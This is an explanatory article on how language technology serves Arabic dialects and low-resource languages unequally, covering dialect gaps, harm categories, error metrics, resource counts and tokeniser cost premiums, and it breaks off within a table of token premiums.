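# Fairness of language technology across dialects and low-resource languages

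## Dialects, low-resource languages and the two kinds of harm

Language technology is software that works with human language, such as tools that translate web pages, remove abusive posts, score reviews as positive or negative and answer questions. It performs best in the standard forms of the few languages for which developers have plenty of text. People who write in other languages or dialects get worse results, sometimes even with ordinary sentences. *Content moderation trends in the MENA region* (Aspen and Singh, 2021) reports that Twitter took down a Saudi user's post about a goal in a football match, probably because the word for a goal in his dialect also means something like "missile". The story came second-hand from an interviewee, and the cause is a guess, since platforms publish very little about why they remove particular posts.

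Current chatbots make the same sort of mistake. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) asked four leading chatbots 31 questions about Saudi Arabic. One question concerned *kubb al-'asha*, an expression from the Hijaz, in western Saudi Arabia, that literally means "pour out the dinner". A father who says it wants his child to confess. Native speakers marked the answers, adding points for each correct element and deducting points for each error, and three of the four chatbots scored below zero on that question. Average scores across all 31 questions ranged from 43% to 53%. The team, which works for the company Perle, rewrote or dropped any question that a chatbot answered perfectly in a trial, so the scores are better evidence of where chatbots fail than of how often.

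Both cases belong to the study of fairness across dialects and low-resource languages, which concerns whether people get comparable service whatever variety they use, and what happens to them when they don't. Its basic measure is the *dialect gap*, the difference in a system's performance between a standard variety and a dialect, ideally on the same content. Arabic is a good place to look for such gaps because developers often treat it as one well-supported language, while most of what its speakers say and type to each other is in dialects with far less support.

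### Arabic and its dialects

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, according to *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. Hardly any of them grew up speaking Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written language of schooling, news and government. In everyday conversation they use dialectal Arabic, the speech of their region. Linguists use the term *diglossia* when a community uses a formal variety and a family of spoken ones for different occasions. Many languages have a similar division, but Aspen and Singh consider Arabic more diglossic than most because its standard form is so far from what people speak.

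Arabic dialects are most broadly divided into two groups, Mashriqi in the east and Maghrebi in North Africa. A common finer division has five: the dialects of the Arabian Peninsula, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi (or Mesopotamian) and Maghrebi. The dialects differ even in their shortest and most common words. The examples below come from the lists of common words for each variety in *Tarab* (2026), a collection of Arabic song lyrics and poetry.

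| Dialect group | Main area | Some frequent words |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | Egypt | *leh* "why", *da* "this" |
| Gulf | Arabian Peninsula | *wenak* "where are you" |
| Levantine | Syria, Jordan, Palestine, Lebanon | *shu* "what", *hek* "like this" |
| Iraqi | Iraq | *shlon* "how", *wen* "where" |
| Maghrebi | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | *'lash* "why", *bghit* "I want" |

"Why" in MSA is *limadha*, which resembles neither the Egyptian nor the Maghrebi word. The dialect groups also vary internally. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (2024) describes Levantine as a continuum with large regional differences, and Saudi Arabia has Najdi, Hijazi and other varieties. Elswah gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

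Dialect words that also exist in MSA with a different meaning are particularly difficult. A word that appears in no MSA text is at least recognizable as unfamiliar. But *abshir*, which a Saudi says to mean "consider it done", means "rejoice" in MSA, and a system trained mostly on formal Arabic can produce a fluent, confident and wrong reading.

Many Arabic speakers write their dialect in Latin letters and numerals, a practice known as *Arabizi*. The numeral 3, for instance, stands for a throat consonant that the Latin alphabet lacks, so the Maghrebi word for "why" is written *3lash*. Arabizi arose partly because early phones and websites did not support Arabic script and partly because many Arabic speakers are bilingual. It has no official spelling, and people can write any dialect in it.

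Writers also switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call *code-switching*. In the Maghreb the other language is often French, a legacy of colonial rule, but some writers use Spanish or English. Maghrebi dialects have also absorbed much from Tamazight and other Amazigh languages. When a sentence mixes Arabic and Latin script, part of it runs from right to left and part from left to right. A tool that sorts text by language before passing it to an Arabic or a French model cannot classify such a sentence correctly, because it contains more than one language.

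### How 100 million speakers can be low-resource

A *low-resource language* is a language or dialect with little usable text, speech or labelled data for building systems, however many people speak it. Labelled data are examples to which people have attached the correct answer, such as "hate speech" or "harmless". The Maghrebi dialects have over 100 million speakers, more than most European languages, but researchers class them as low-resource.

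Diglossia explains much of this. Language models learn from written text, and Moroccans and Algerians do most of their formal writing, including textbooks, contracts and newspapers, in MSA or French. The dialect appears in speech, private messages and comment threads, which are harder for developers to collect. When it is written, it may be in Arabic script, Arabizi or a mixture of the two.

Labelled data are scarce for a different reason, which is that labelling requires paying someone who knows the dialect. Researchers from the Maghreb told Elswah that companies hire annotators who do not speak Maghrebi dialects, and that this makes the labels inconsistent. Even where a labelled dataset exists, a classifier trained on it can therefore learn the wrong patterns.

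Both shortages raise the question of who attracts investment. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) predicted the number of research papers on each language with substantially less error from its speakers' approximate economic output than from the number of speakers. The two quantities are correlated, so the finding does not prove that money drives research, though it fits what one would expect of an industry that sells products. The study also found that question-answering systems did worse on every group of spoken Arabic dialects it compared than on MSA, with only small differences among the dialects. It estimated that such systems were about 10% less useful to Swahili speakers on the Tanzanian coast than to those in Kenya.

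"Low-resource" is a matter of degree, and it describes the data available for a language rather than the language itself. Egyptian Arabic has more data than Moroccan Arabic and less than Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Across the world's languages, the number of speakers is a poor guide to how many models and datasets a language has.

### Representational and allocative harm

Deciding whether a measured dialect gap is an injustice, and of what sort, takes further argument. The usual vocabulary for that argument dates from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented *The Problem With Bias*, a paper that separated allocative from representational harms. Crawford then brought the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote, *The Trouble with Bias*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

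*Allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds an opportunity, resource or service from a group or distributes it unfairly. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) restates the 2017 definition in nearly those terms, and the usual example is a refused loan. *Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes, misdescribes or erases a group, even if no one is refused a loan or loses a job. Software does this kind of harm when it marks a dialect as bad spelling or fails to recognize it as a language.

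*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) reports that Crawford's keynote went further, placing biases that cause representational harm at the root of all forms of allocative harm. This looks too strong as a general claim. If a filter deletes a post about football because its training data held few Saudi match reports, the user loses an audience even though no demeaning picture of Saudis was involved. One could reply that leaving a dialect out of the data is itself a form of erasure, but that makes the claim true more or less by definition.

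Researchers have adopted the terms of this distinction more than they have applied it. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the research field behind language technology. They mainly criticised researchers for calling a system's behaviour "biased" without explaining which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. About a third of the papers were motivated only by performance, with no apparent ethical concern. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, and only four proposed any way to measure it. Researchers often measured a stereotype inside a model and then suggested, without detail, that it might someday harm job applicants. These counts describe the field as of May 2020.

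Their example is African American English (AAE), a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, with its own regular grammar. Earlier studies had found that toxicity detectors, which score text for offensiveness, give higher scores to tweets with features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues describe several harms that may follow. Readers may come to think worse of AAE, which is a representational harm. A platform may remove more tweets by AAE speakers, leaving them less room to take part, which is an allocative harm. Speakers may also change how they write to avoid these effects, a harm that would not show up in counts of removed tweets. Schools, landlords and courts already penalise people for speaking AAE, so these harms would add to existing discrimination.

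That last step needs changing for Arabic, because AAE speakers are a minority facing racism, whereas nearly every Arabic speaker speaks some dialect. System failures presumably do the most harm to people who cannot easily switch to MSA, French or English, meaning those with less schooling, and to countries whose dialect has the least data. Researchers who follow Blodgett and colleagues' demand to say who is harmed will therefore reach a different answer in Rabat than in Chicago, and they cannot reach it from a measured gap alone.

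Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance between groups as representational harm, alongside denigrating language. There is a case for this classification, since speakers of a dialect may infer from a product that fails on it that the makers did not have them in mind. Blodgett and colleagues repeat an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin in which an Apple employee working on the voice assistant Siri asked about African American English and was told by a boss that Apple products were for the premium market.

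But poor service can also be an allocative harm, because the service is often what is being allocated. If a Moroccan user reports harassment in Moroccan Arabic and gets no response because the filter cannot process the language, that user has lost protection that someone writing in English would have had. This harm occurs even though nobody has depicted the user in any way. It seems better to treat poor performance as a possible cause of either harm, or both. The Saudi football fan lost readers and was also, by implication, taken for someone making threats. The consequences of an error depend greatly on its direction, and understanding that requires knowing how researchers count errors.

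### Counting errors

A filter that sorts posts into harmful and harmless can make two kinds of error. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that it flags, and its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful posts that it misses. On a platform, false positives lead to *over-enforcement*, removing posts that break no rule, and false negatives lead to *under-enforcement*, leaving up posts that do.

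*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts that the filter flags, so it equals one minus the false negative rate.

Suppose 1,000 posts include 50 harmful ones. The filter catches 40 of these and flags 38 of the 950 harmless posts. Its false positive rate is 4%, its false negative rate 20% and its recall 80%. Its precision is 40 out of 78, about 51%, so nearly half of the posts it flags are harmless. Even a low false positive rate can produce this large a share of wrong flags when harmless posts greatly outnumber harmful ones.

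*Accuracy*, the share of all posts that the filter sorts correctly, is 95.2% here. That sounds good until one considers a filter that never flags anything: it gets all 950 harmless posts right and scores 95.0%. To avoid rewarding such idleness, researchers often report the *F1 score*, which combines the precision P and recall R of a class:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so the rare harmful class counts as much as the common harmless one. The working filter has a macro-F1 of about 0.80, and the idle one about 0.49.

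Two systems can have the same macro-F1 score but make opposite errors. For example, given 50 harmful and 50 harmless posts, a filter that wrongly flags 20 harmless posts and misses nothing scores 0.79, and so does one that misses 20 harmful posts and wrongly flags nothing. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real systems for detecting sexism in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments. One was a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text and widely used in chatbots. The others were encoders, smaller models that turn text into numbers and that developers usually tune for one classification task. Their macro-F1 scores were fairly close, but the LLM flagged religious advice about modest dress, while the encoders missed implicit sexism. These errors harm different people in different ways, so a fair comparison needs both error rates.

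### Averages that hide a dialect

All of these measures can also be misleading when they pool several groups. Suppose a test contains 900 posts in dialect A and 100 in dialect B, and a system correctly classifies 96% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 93.4%, or 934 of the 1,000 posts. A buyer who saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect that the system misclassifies 30% of the posts in dialect B.

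Pooling also distorts developers' incentives. Raising accuracy on dialect B from 70% to 96% would get 26 more posts right, while raising it on dialect A from 96% to 99% would get 27 more right. A team trying to raise the pooled score would therefore do slightly better to improve dialect A, where the system already works well.

The remedy is to report accuracy for each group separately and to put the worst group's accuracy (70%) or the gap (26 percentage points) next to the average. The worst group's accuracy is the safer headline figure, because a developer can close the gap by making the system less accurate on dialect A. But estimating it reliably takes enough data. With 100 posts, an observed accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 61% to 79%, and among many small groups, one will look bad by chance.

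*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern outside the arithmetic classroom. For this benchmark, native speakers wrote about 24,000 safe and unsafe requests to chatbots in MSA and five dialects, and the researchers trained classifiers to tell the safe requests from the unsafe ones. The best classifier reached 97% accuracy on all 4,810 test items, but 87% on the 469 Moroccan items. Moroccan made up a tenth of the test and, going by these figures, roughly two-fifths of the errors. In naming the kind of harm, macro-F1 was 0.90 overall and 0.69 for Moroccan.

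Even separate figures can mislead if the groups contain different material. In that dataset, every safe request in Algerian or Palestinian belongs to the adult-content category, which has no unsafe requests in those two dialects. A classifier could therefore label requests by topic alone, so the high scores for Algerian and Palestinian (macro-F1 of 0.95 and 0.97) may overstate how well it works. Moroccan has safe and unsafe requests on the same topics, which makes them harder to classify. But topics alone do not seem to explain its lower score of 0.85, because Syrian and MSA have the same overlap and both score 0.96.

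A cleaner design holds the content fixed. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 8,270 harmful requests in MSA and five regional varieties, so subject matter cannot explain differences in a chatbot's responses. Some requests may sound less natural as a result, since a sentence carried over from another variety is not always what a Moroccan would have typed.

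## How language resources are distributed among the world's languages

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have almost no data or software, while a few have enormous amounts. Researchers measure this inequality by counting datasets, counting models, or estimating how well the tools work and for how many people. All three methods put English at the top and thousands of small languages at the bottom. They are less reliable for Arabic because each can count it as a single language.

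### Counting datasets and models

The inequality was already extreme before chatbots came into wide use. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes, based on how many labelled datasets each had in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia articles it had, as a stand-in for unlabelled text. The lowest class, with almost nothing of either kind, had 2,191 languages and about a billion speakers. The highest had 2.5 billion speakers and only seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Number of speakers did not explain the difference. Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali, with 18 million, had 5,500 articles and two datasets.

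Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) updated the count and expanded it to 6,003 languages in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. They counted the models and datasets for each language on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, using archived copies of the site from each December from 2020 to 2025.

They then ranked the languages by number of models. If the counts follow a *power law*, the language at rank k has roughly this many models:

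models = C / k^α

Here C is a constant, and the exponent α determines how steeply the counts fall. With α = 1, the second language has half as many models as the first, and the third has a third as many. Occhini and colleagues found a *broken* power law, with an exponent of 0.89 down to about rank 116 and 1.69 after that. Doubling the rank cuts the expected number of models by about 46% near the top and by about 69% further down.

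The language at rank 116 is Maithili, spoken in India and Nepal. Nearly all the languages ranked above it are official languages of a state or an international body, so Occhini and colleagues interpret the break as the point where institutional support ends. That is plausible, but the break is only where two fitted lines cross, so the languages at ranks 110 and 120 are probably in a similar position.

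The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes, measures the inequality as a single number. It is 0 if every language has the same number of models and approaches 1 if one language has them all. Occhini and colleagues calculated 0.910, the same value as if 9% of languages shared all the models equally and the other 91% had none.

English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the lowest-resource languages gained about four each. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening exponentially. The absolute gap is growing, but it would grow even if every language's total rose by the same percentage, so these two figures do not show that small languages are losing share.

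### Speakers and models

Languages with more speakers tend to have more models, but the relationship is weak. Occhini and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the two quantities, leaving out languages with no models. On that line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. The line accounts for about 30% of the variation in model counts on the logarithmic scale (*R squared* = 0.304).

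Some very large languages have few models. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, and Wu Chinese, with about 80 million around Shanghai, have 10 models each. Chittagonian, in south-eastern Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria.

Most languages with more models than expected for their size are European, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Latin and Old English also have more than expected, probably because scholars value them and their texts are out of copyright. But languages in rich countries are not always better covered. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of Australia's.

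Blasi and colleagues found that economic output predicts research on a language better than speaker numbers do. They assigned each language a share of its country's output in proportion to its speakers, so an Indigenous language with a few hundred speakers in Queensland is assigned very little.

### What a count of models leaves out

The number of models available for a language does not measure how well they work. Counting models makes a language with ten bad models look better served than a language with one excellent model, which may also serve a hundred other languages.

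Occhini and colleagues accept that a model's presence on Hugging Face is evidence of effort, not quality. As one check, they searched research papers for *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems. Benchmarks were concentrated in much the same languages as models, and languages below about rank 196 were more likely than not to have none. As a second check, they repeated the count with only the models and datasets built for a single language, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.966.

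The second check shows that multilingual models make the distribution look more equal than dedicated work on each language would, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a multilingual model serves Igbo speakers well, leaving it out of the count omits a model that benefits them. Many people now use language technology mainly through a few large commercial chatbots, and the number of models tagged as Igbo is a poor measure of how well those chatbots handle the language. Having thousands of times more models than Wu also doesn't mean that English is thousands of times better served.

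Multilingual systems may not serve all the languages they list. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections. These came from five large datasets that developers had gathered automatically, mostly from the web. In 87 of the collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was. Much of one collection labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of one labelled Hawaiian was Twi. Latin-script collections for languages such as Arabic, which are usually written in another script, were among the worst. Text collected as Arabizi was mostly in other languages or in no language at all.

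Kreutzer and colleagues call one consequence *representation washing*. A dataset that lists many low-resource languages can give researchers a sense of progress even if its contents are poor. They describe something closer to an honest mistake than to bad faith, and averages make this mistake easy. In one of the datasets, mC4, 93% of sentences were acceptable when every sentence counted equally, but 72% when every language counted equally. Occhini and colleagues extend the criticism to projects that add languages to AI systems without making the systems work well in them, particularly in health care and education. The audit is strong evidence of representation washing in the datasets of 2021. Finding out whether it also occurs in a present-day chatbot requires tests in each language, which, judging by the benchmark count, are often missing.

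### Weighting usefulness by demand

Blasi and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids counting models. It has two ingredients. The *utility* u of a technology in a language is its performance divided by the best performance possible, so it runs from 0 to 1. The *demand* d is the weight the language receives. For a language with n speakers,

d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

and the overall score is

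M = sum of d × u over all languages

The exponent τ (tau) ranges from 0 to 1. At τ = 1, a language's weight is its share of all speakers. At τ = 0, every language has the same weight, because any number to the power of 0 is 1. Values in between give more weight to languages with more speakers, but the differences are smaller than at τ = 1.

Take three languages with 90, 9 and 1 million speakers, and suppose a technology has utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in them.

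| Speakers | Utility | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 9 million | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| **Overall score M** | | **0.855** | **0.74** | **0.47** |

At τ = 1 the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.855, which looks good even though the smallest language has a utility of 0. At τ = 0 it is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.47. Raising the smallest language's utility from 0 to 0.9 would add 0.009 to the first score and 0.3 to the second. Choosing τ is therefore partly a moral decision about who should be served first.

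The choice of weighting makes a large difference with real data. For machine translation from English, Blasi and colleagues calculated 0.25 when they weighted by speakers and about 0.005 when they weighted languages equally. The second figure is so low mainly because published results covered only 101 languages and the rest counted as zero. A zero understates performance for any language that a system handles tolerably but nobody has tested. Both figures also predate today's chatbots.

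### Arabic as one entry

Blasi and colleagues counted speakers of all varieties of Arabic together in their population figures. They also assumed that every named language has a standard version that all its speakers understand and accept, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. They lacked the data to do otherwise for most of their results.

Treating Arabic as a single language can hide a system's weaker performance in its dialects. Suppose a system has a utility of 0.8 in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and 0.5 in every dialect (the numbers are invented). If Arabic is a single entry with the MSA score, 400 million people appear to receive 0.8. If each dialect has its own entry, the same people appear to receive 0.5, which is closer to what they would get if they wrote the way they speak.

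Splitting Arabic into five dialects can also change its total weight. At τ = 1 the total stays the same, because the number of speakers does. At τ = 0, which treats all languages equally, the five dialects together get about five times the weight of a single Arabic entry. The result at τ = 0 therefore depends on where people draw the line between a language and a dialect. If Arabic is a single entry, all its speakers together get the same weight as the speakers of a language used in one village.

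Dataset labels make the split difficult. As Kreutzer and colleagues point out, the standard code *ar* technically covers every variety of Arabic, but by convention it means Modern Standard Arabic. A model tagged *ar* may have learned from a lot of Egyptian Arabic or from none.

Giving a dialect its own entry doesn't guarantee a sensible figure either. At the start of 2024, the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia had about 1.62 million articles, more than the 1.23 million in the main Arabic edition, while the Moroccan edition had fewer than 10,000. By Joshi and colleagues' proxy, Egyptian would have more unlabelled text than MSA. But *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports that one account created 1.44 million of the Egyptian articles. A few users had run more than a million English articles through Google Translate with simple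 templates and without checking the results. Among articles of at least 50 words, the Egyptian ones averaged 100 words and those in the main edition 300.

More Wikipedia text is not necessarily more useful. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), models trained on automatically cleaned Wikipedias often did as well as models trained on the full versions, and sometimes better. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little consensus on what qualifies. This may be because a language can be rich in one kind of data and poor in another.

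Occhini and colleagues do list Moroccan Arabic separately, and it stands out in their readiness index, EQUATE, which estimates how feasible it would be to develop language technology for each language. The index combines 29 features in three groups: existing AI resources, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and social and economic conditions such as education. The weights come from surveys of 48 experts. The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that strength in one group cannot easily make up for weakness in another. For example, group scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63.

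Moroccan Arabic meets the infrastructure and socioeconomic conditions but has little digital text. Over 90% of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak it. Occhini and colleagues suggest that developers pass over it because they expect MSA to reach more people. The index places each language at one point on the map and takes many of its figures from the surrounding region or country. This method is crude for a dialect spoken across a whole country and even less suited to MSA, which has no home region. Occhini and colleagues also stress that a high score does not mean speakers want the technology.

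### Does scarcity reinforce itself?

Many researchers think that scarce data perpetuates itself. Tools built from little text work poorly, so speakers who find them poor switch to another language online and leave even less text for the next generation of tools. *Language Diversity* (2025) describes this loop for Yoruba, Amharic and Kinyarwanda, and *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) warns that some Kurdish speakers may move to Persian or Arabic online. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, mainstream devices and software leave more than 6,000 languages unsupported, so their speakers can hardly produce digital text at all.

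There is good evidence that scarce data leads to poor tools. Across 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between the amount of data and the quality of one system's translations. The correlation rose to 0.73 when they measured the data by the estimated number of good sentences.

Some evidence suggests that poor tools change people's behaviour. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, people used English more than would be expected from the estimated share of people who know it. Languages in which models scored below about 65 on a multilingual knowledge test, including Arabic, appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use generally rose with performance.

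The loop would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in most countries, and a pupil taught in English will probably ask about homework in English even if the chatbot's Amharic is good. On the other hand, Daepp and Slaughter left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so they may have missed people who quit after bad answers. They make no causal claim, and models have improved since 2024.

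*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use across 147 countries and economies. In countries whose main language is low-resource, about 10% of working-age people used AI in 2025. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that the share would have been about 12% if the language had been better resourced. The 95% interval for that estimate is wide, from 10.4% to 13.8%, and two of their four statistical methods gave intervals for the gap that just included zero. They classed countries by main national language, so Egypt and Algeria count as intermediate because of Arabic, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo counts as high-resource, presumably because of French. They measured whether people use AI at all, whereas the loop concerns which language people use. The gap did not change significantly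 from 2024 to 2025, but one year is too short to rule out a slow spiral.

The last step of the loop, in which less use leads to scarcer data and worse tools, is the least tested. Testing it would require following the same communities for years. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) splits the loop into separate hypotheses about minority languages such as Hakka in Taiwan, and treats its effect on communities' language use as an open question.

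Poor tools could also damage later ones even if nobody abandons a language. According to *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), much of the web text in lower-resource languages is machine translated, and much of the source text seems to be low-quality English written to earn advertising money. Developers then train new models on these translations. The Egyptian Wikipedia is a well-documented case, and in earlier experiments Alshahrani and colleagues found that models trained on bot-written or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on human writing.

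A language can escape either loop. Breton has as many models as Igbo, even though it has few speakers and nearly all of them also know French. This suggests that public money and institutional support can make up for a great deal of missing text.

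## How models read dialect spelling, words and grammar

Before a model can classify or answer a sentence, software cuts the sentence into pieces and turns the pieces into numbers. A shortage of dialect text affects both this step and what the model has learned about the pieces. The first problem is that most dialects have no official spelling.

### Spellings and false friends

Iraqi Arabic has no standard spelling. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, therefore uses its own conventions, including letters borrowed from Persian for some Iraqi sounds, but people typing on a phone follow their own habits. Spelling varies even in the Cairo dialect, which has more resources than any other. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) lists two spellings each for "outside" and "like this". Human readers hardly notice such differences,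 but a model may have seen one spelling thousands of times and the other only rarely.

Arabizi adds more spelling variants. Writers used to French spelling write the Maghrebi *3lash* ("why") as *3lach*. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026) gives the same Moroccan sentences in Arabizi and in Arabic script. In a request to explain correlation and causation, the Arabizi version keeps "correlation" in Latin letters, while the Arabic-script version spells the French pronunciation in Arabic letters. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) has an unrelated word for correlation, so a model needs to connect three written forms with one idea.

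The opposite problem is one written form with several meanings, as with the Saudi *abshir*. In Iraq, *hwaya* means "many", while the MSA word *hiwaya* means "hobby". Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so the two words are usually spelled the same, and only context distinguishes them. Even when a text is known to be in dialect, the meaning can be unclear, since *qar'a* means different things in Algeria and Tunisia.

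### How a tokeniser cuts up text

A *tokeniser* is a program that splits text into *tokens*, which are pieces from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with the phrase "she shakes shoes", which has 16 characters including spaces. The pair *s* and *h* occurs three times, so *sh* becomes a token. The next two joins produce a space followed by *sh*, and then *es*, which reduces the phrase to nine tokens. Building a real tokeniser takes tens of thousands of joins or more, using a huge collection of text.

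The tokeniser joins strings that are frequent in that collection, which is mostly English. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cut *limadha*, the MSA word for "why", into five single letters. The same tokeniser had one token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which probably came from an online shop.

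The usual measure of this inequality is the *token premium*:

token premium = tokens needed in one variety / tokens needed for the same content in English

Petrov and colleagues (2023) calculated premiums from about 2,000 sentences translated into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the premium was 3.04 for MSA and about 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) examined how such premiums affect the price of using commercial models in 22 languages.

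Premiums have fallen considerably since then. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) compared GPT-4's tokeniser with the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses, has twice the vocabulary. The premium fell from 5.90 to 1.72 for Bengali and from 7.63 to 1.98 for Tamil. Odia, spoken in eastern India, still needs five times as many tokens as English, and Santali in its own script needs almost 14 times as many, slightly more than before.

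*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a premium of 1.44 for Arabic on the newer tokeniser. The text was machine-translated programming help that kept error names and code in English, which probably lowers the figure. In the paper's Bengali data, removing the items with the most English raised the premium.

Some published premiums compare tokens per word, which exaggerates the disadvantage of languages that express more in each word and so need fewer words. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports per-word premiums of 1.54 for Swahili and 7.36 for Amharic on GPT-5's tokeniser. Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences with the same tokeniser and found a premium of 5.91 for Amharic.

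### Price, speed and usable context

Most companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Arimbur and colleagues imagine a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the monthly bill in English is

80 × $2.50 + 40 × $10 = $600

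With a premium of 1.6, a reasonable figure for Arabic on this tokeniser, the same conversations cost $960. They also take longer, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 400-token English answer takes 4 seconds, and its 640-token Arabic equivalent takes 6.4.

The premium also reduces how much fits into the *context window*, the most text a model can process at once. In Arabic, a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much content as 80,000 tokens of English (128,000 / 1.6), so a long conversation or contract exceeds the limit sooner.

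This example overstates the extra cost if the developer adds fixed instructions in English to every conversation, since those cost the same whatever the user's language. The developer pays the bill, so someone using a free chatbot may notice only that it is slower or that they reach a usage limit sooner. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of language. Arimbur and colleagues calculate that the English workload costs about 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. Still, a fivefold premium could easily make a service not worth offering to Odia speakers.

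### Do Arabic dialects need more tokens than MSA?

Arabic dialects mostly don't have higher premiums than MSA, even though tokenisers are trained on less dialect text. On GPT-4's tokeniser, Petrov and colleagues found premiums between 2.83 for North Levantine and 3.04 for Najdi, with Moroccan and Egyptian at 2.96. None was higher than MSA's.

These figures may be more favourable to the dialects than figures from ordinary messages would be. The translators worked from encyclopaedia-style sentences, and according to the dataset's documentation they translated some languages' versions from MSA instead of English. If they did this for the dialects, their translations probably resemble MSA more than ordinary messages do. Petrov and colleagues also ran the tokeniser of ArabicBERT, an Arabic encoder, on travel phrases in 25 city dialects from the MADAR collection. The Jeddah dialect needed 9% fewer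 tokens than MSA, while the Rabat dialect needed 17% more, the highest figure. The dialect of Fes, also in Morocco, had the second-highest.

Boisnard's test covers newer models and includes Arabizi, but it has only ten sentences. It gave these premiums relative to English:

| Variety | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1.62 | 2.07 | 3.94 |
| Moroccan, Arabic script | 1.59 | 1.85 | 3.46 |
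| Moroccan, Arabizi | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.96 |

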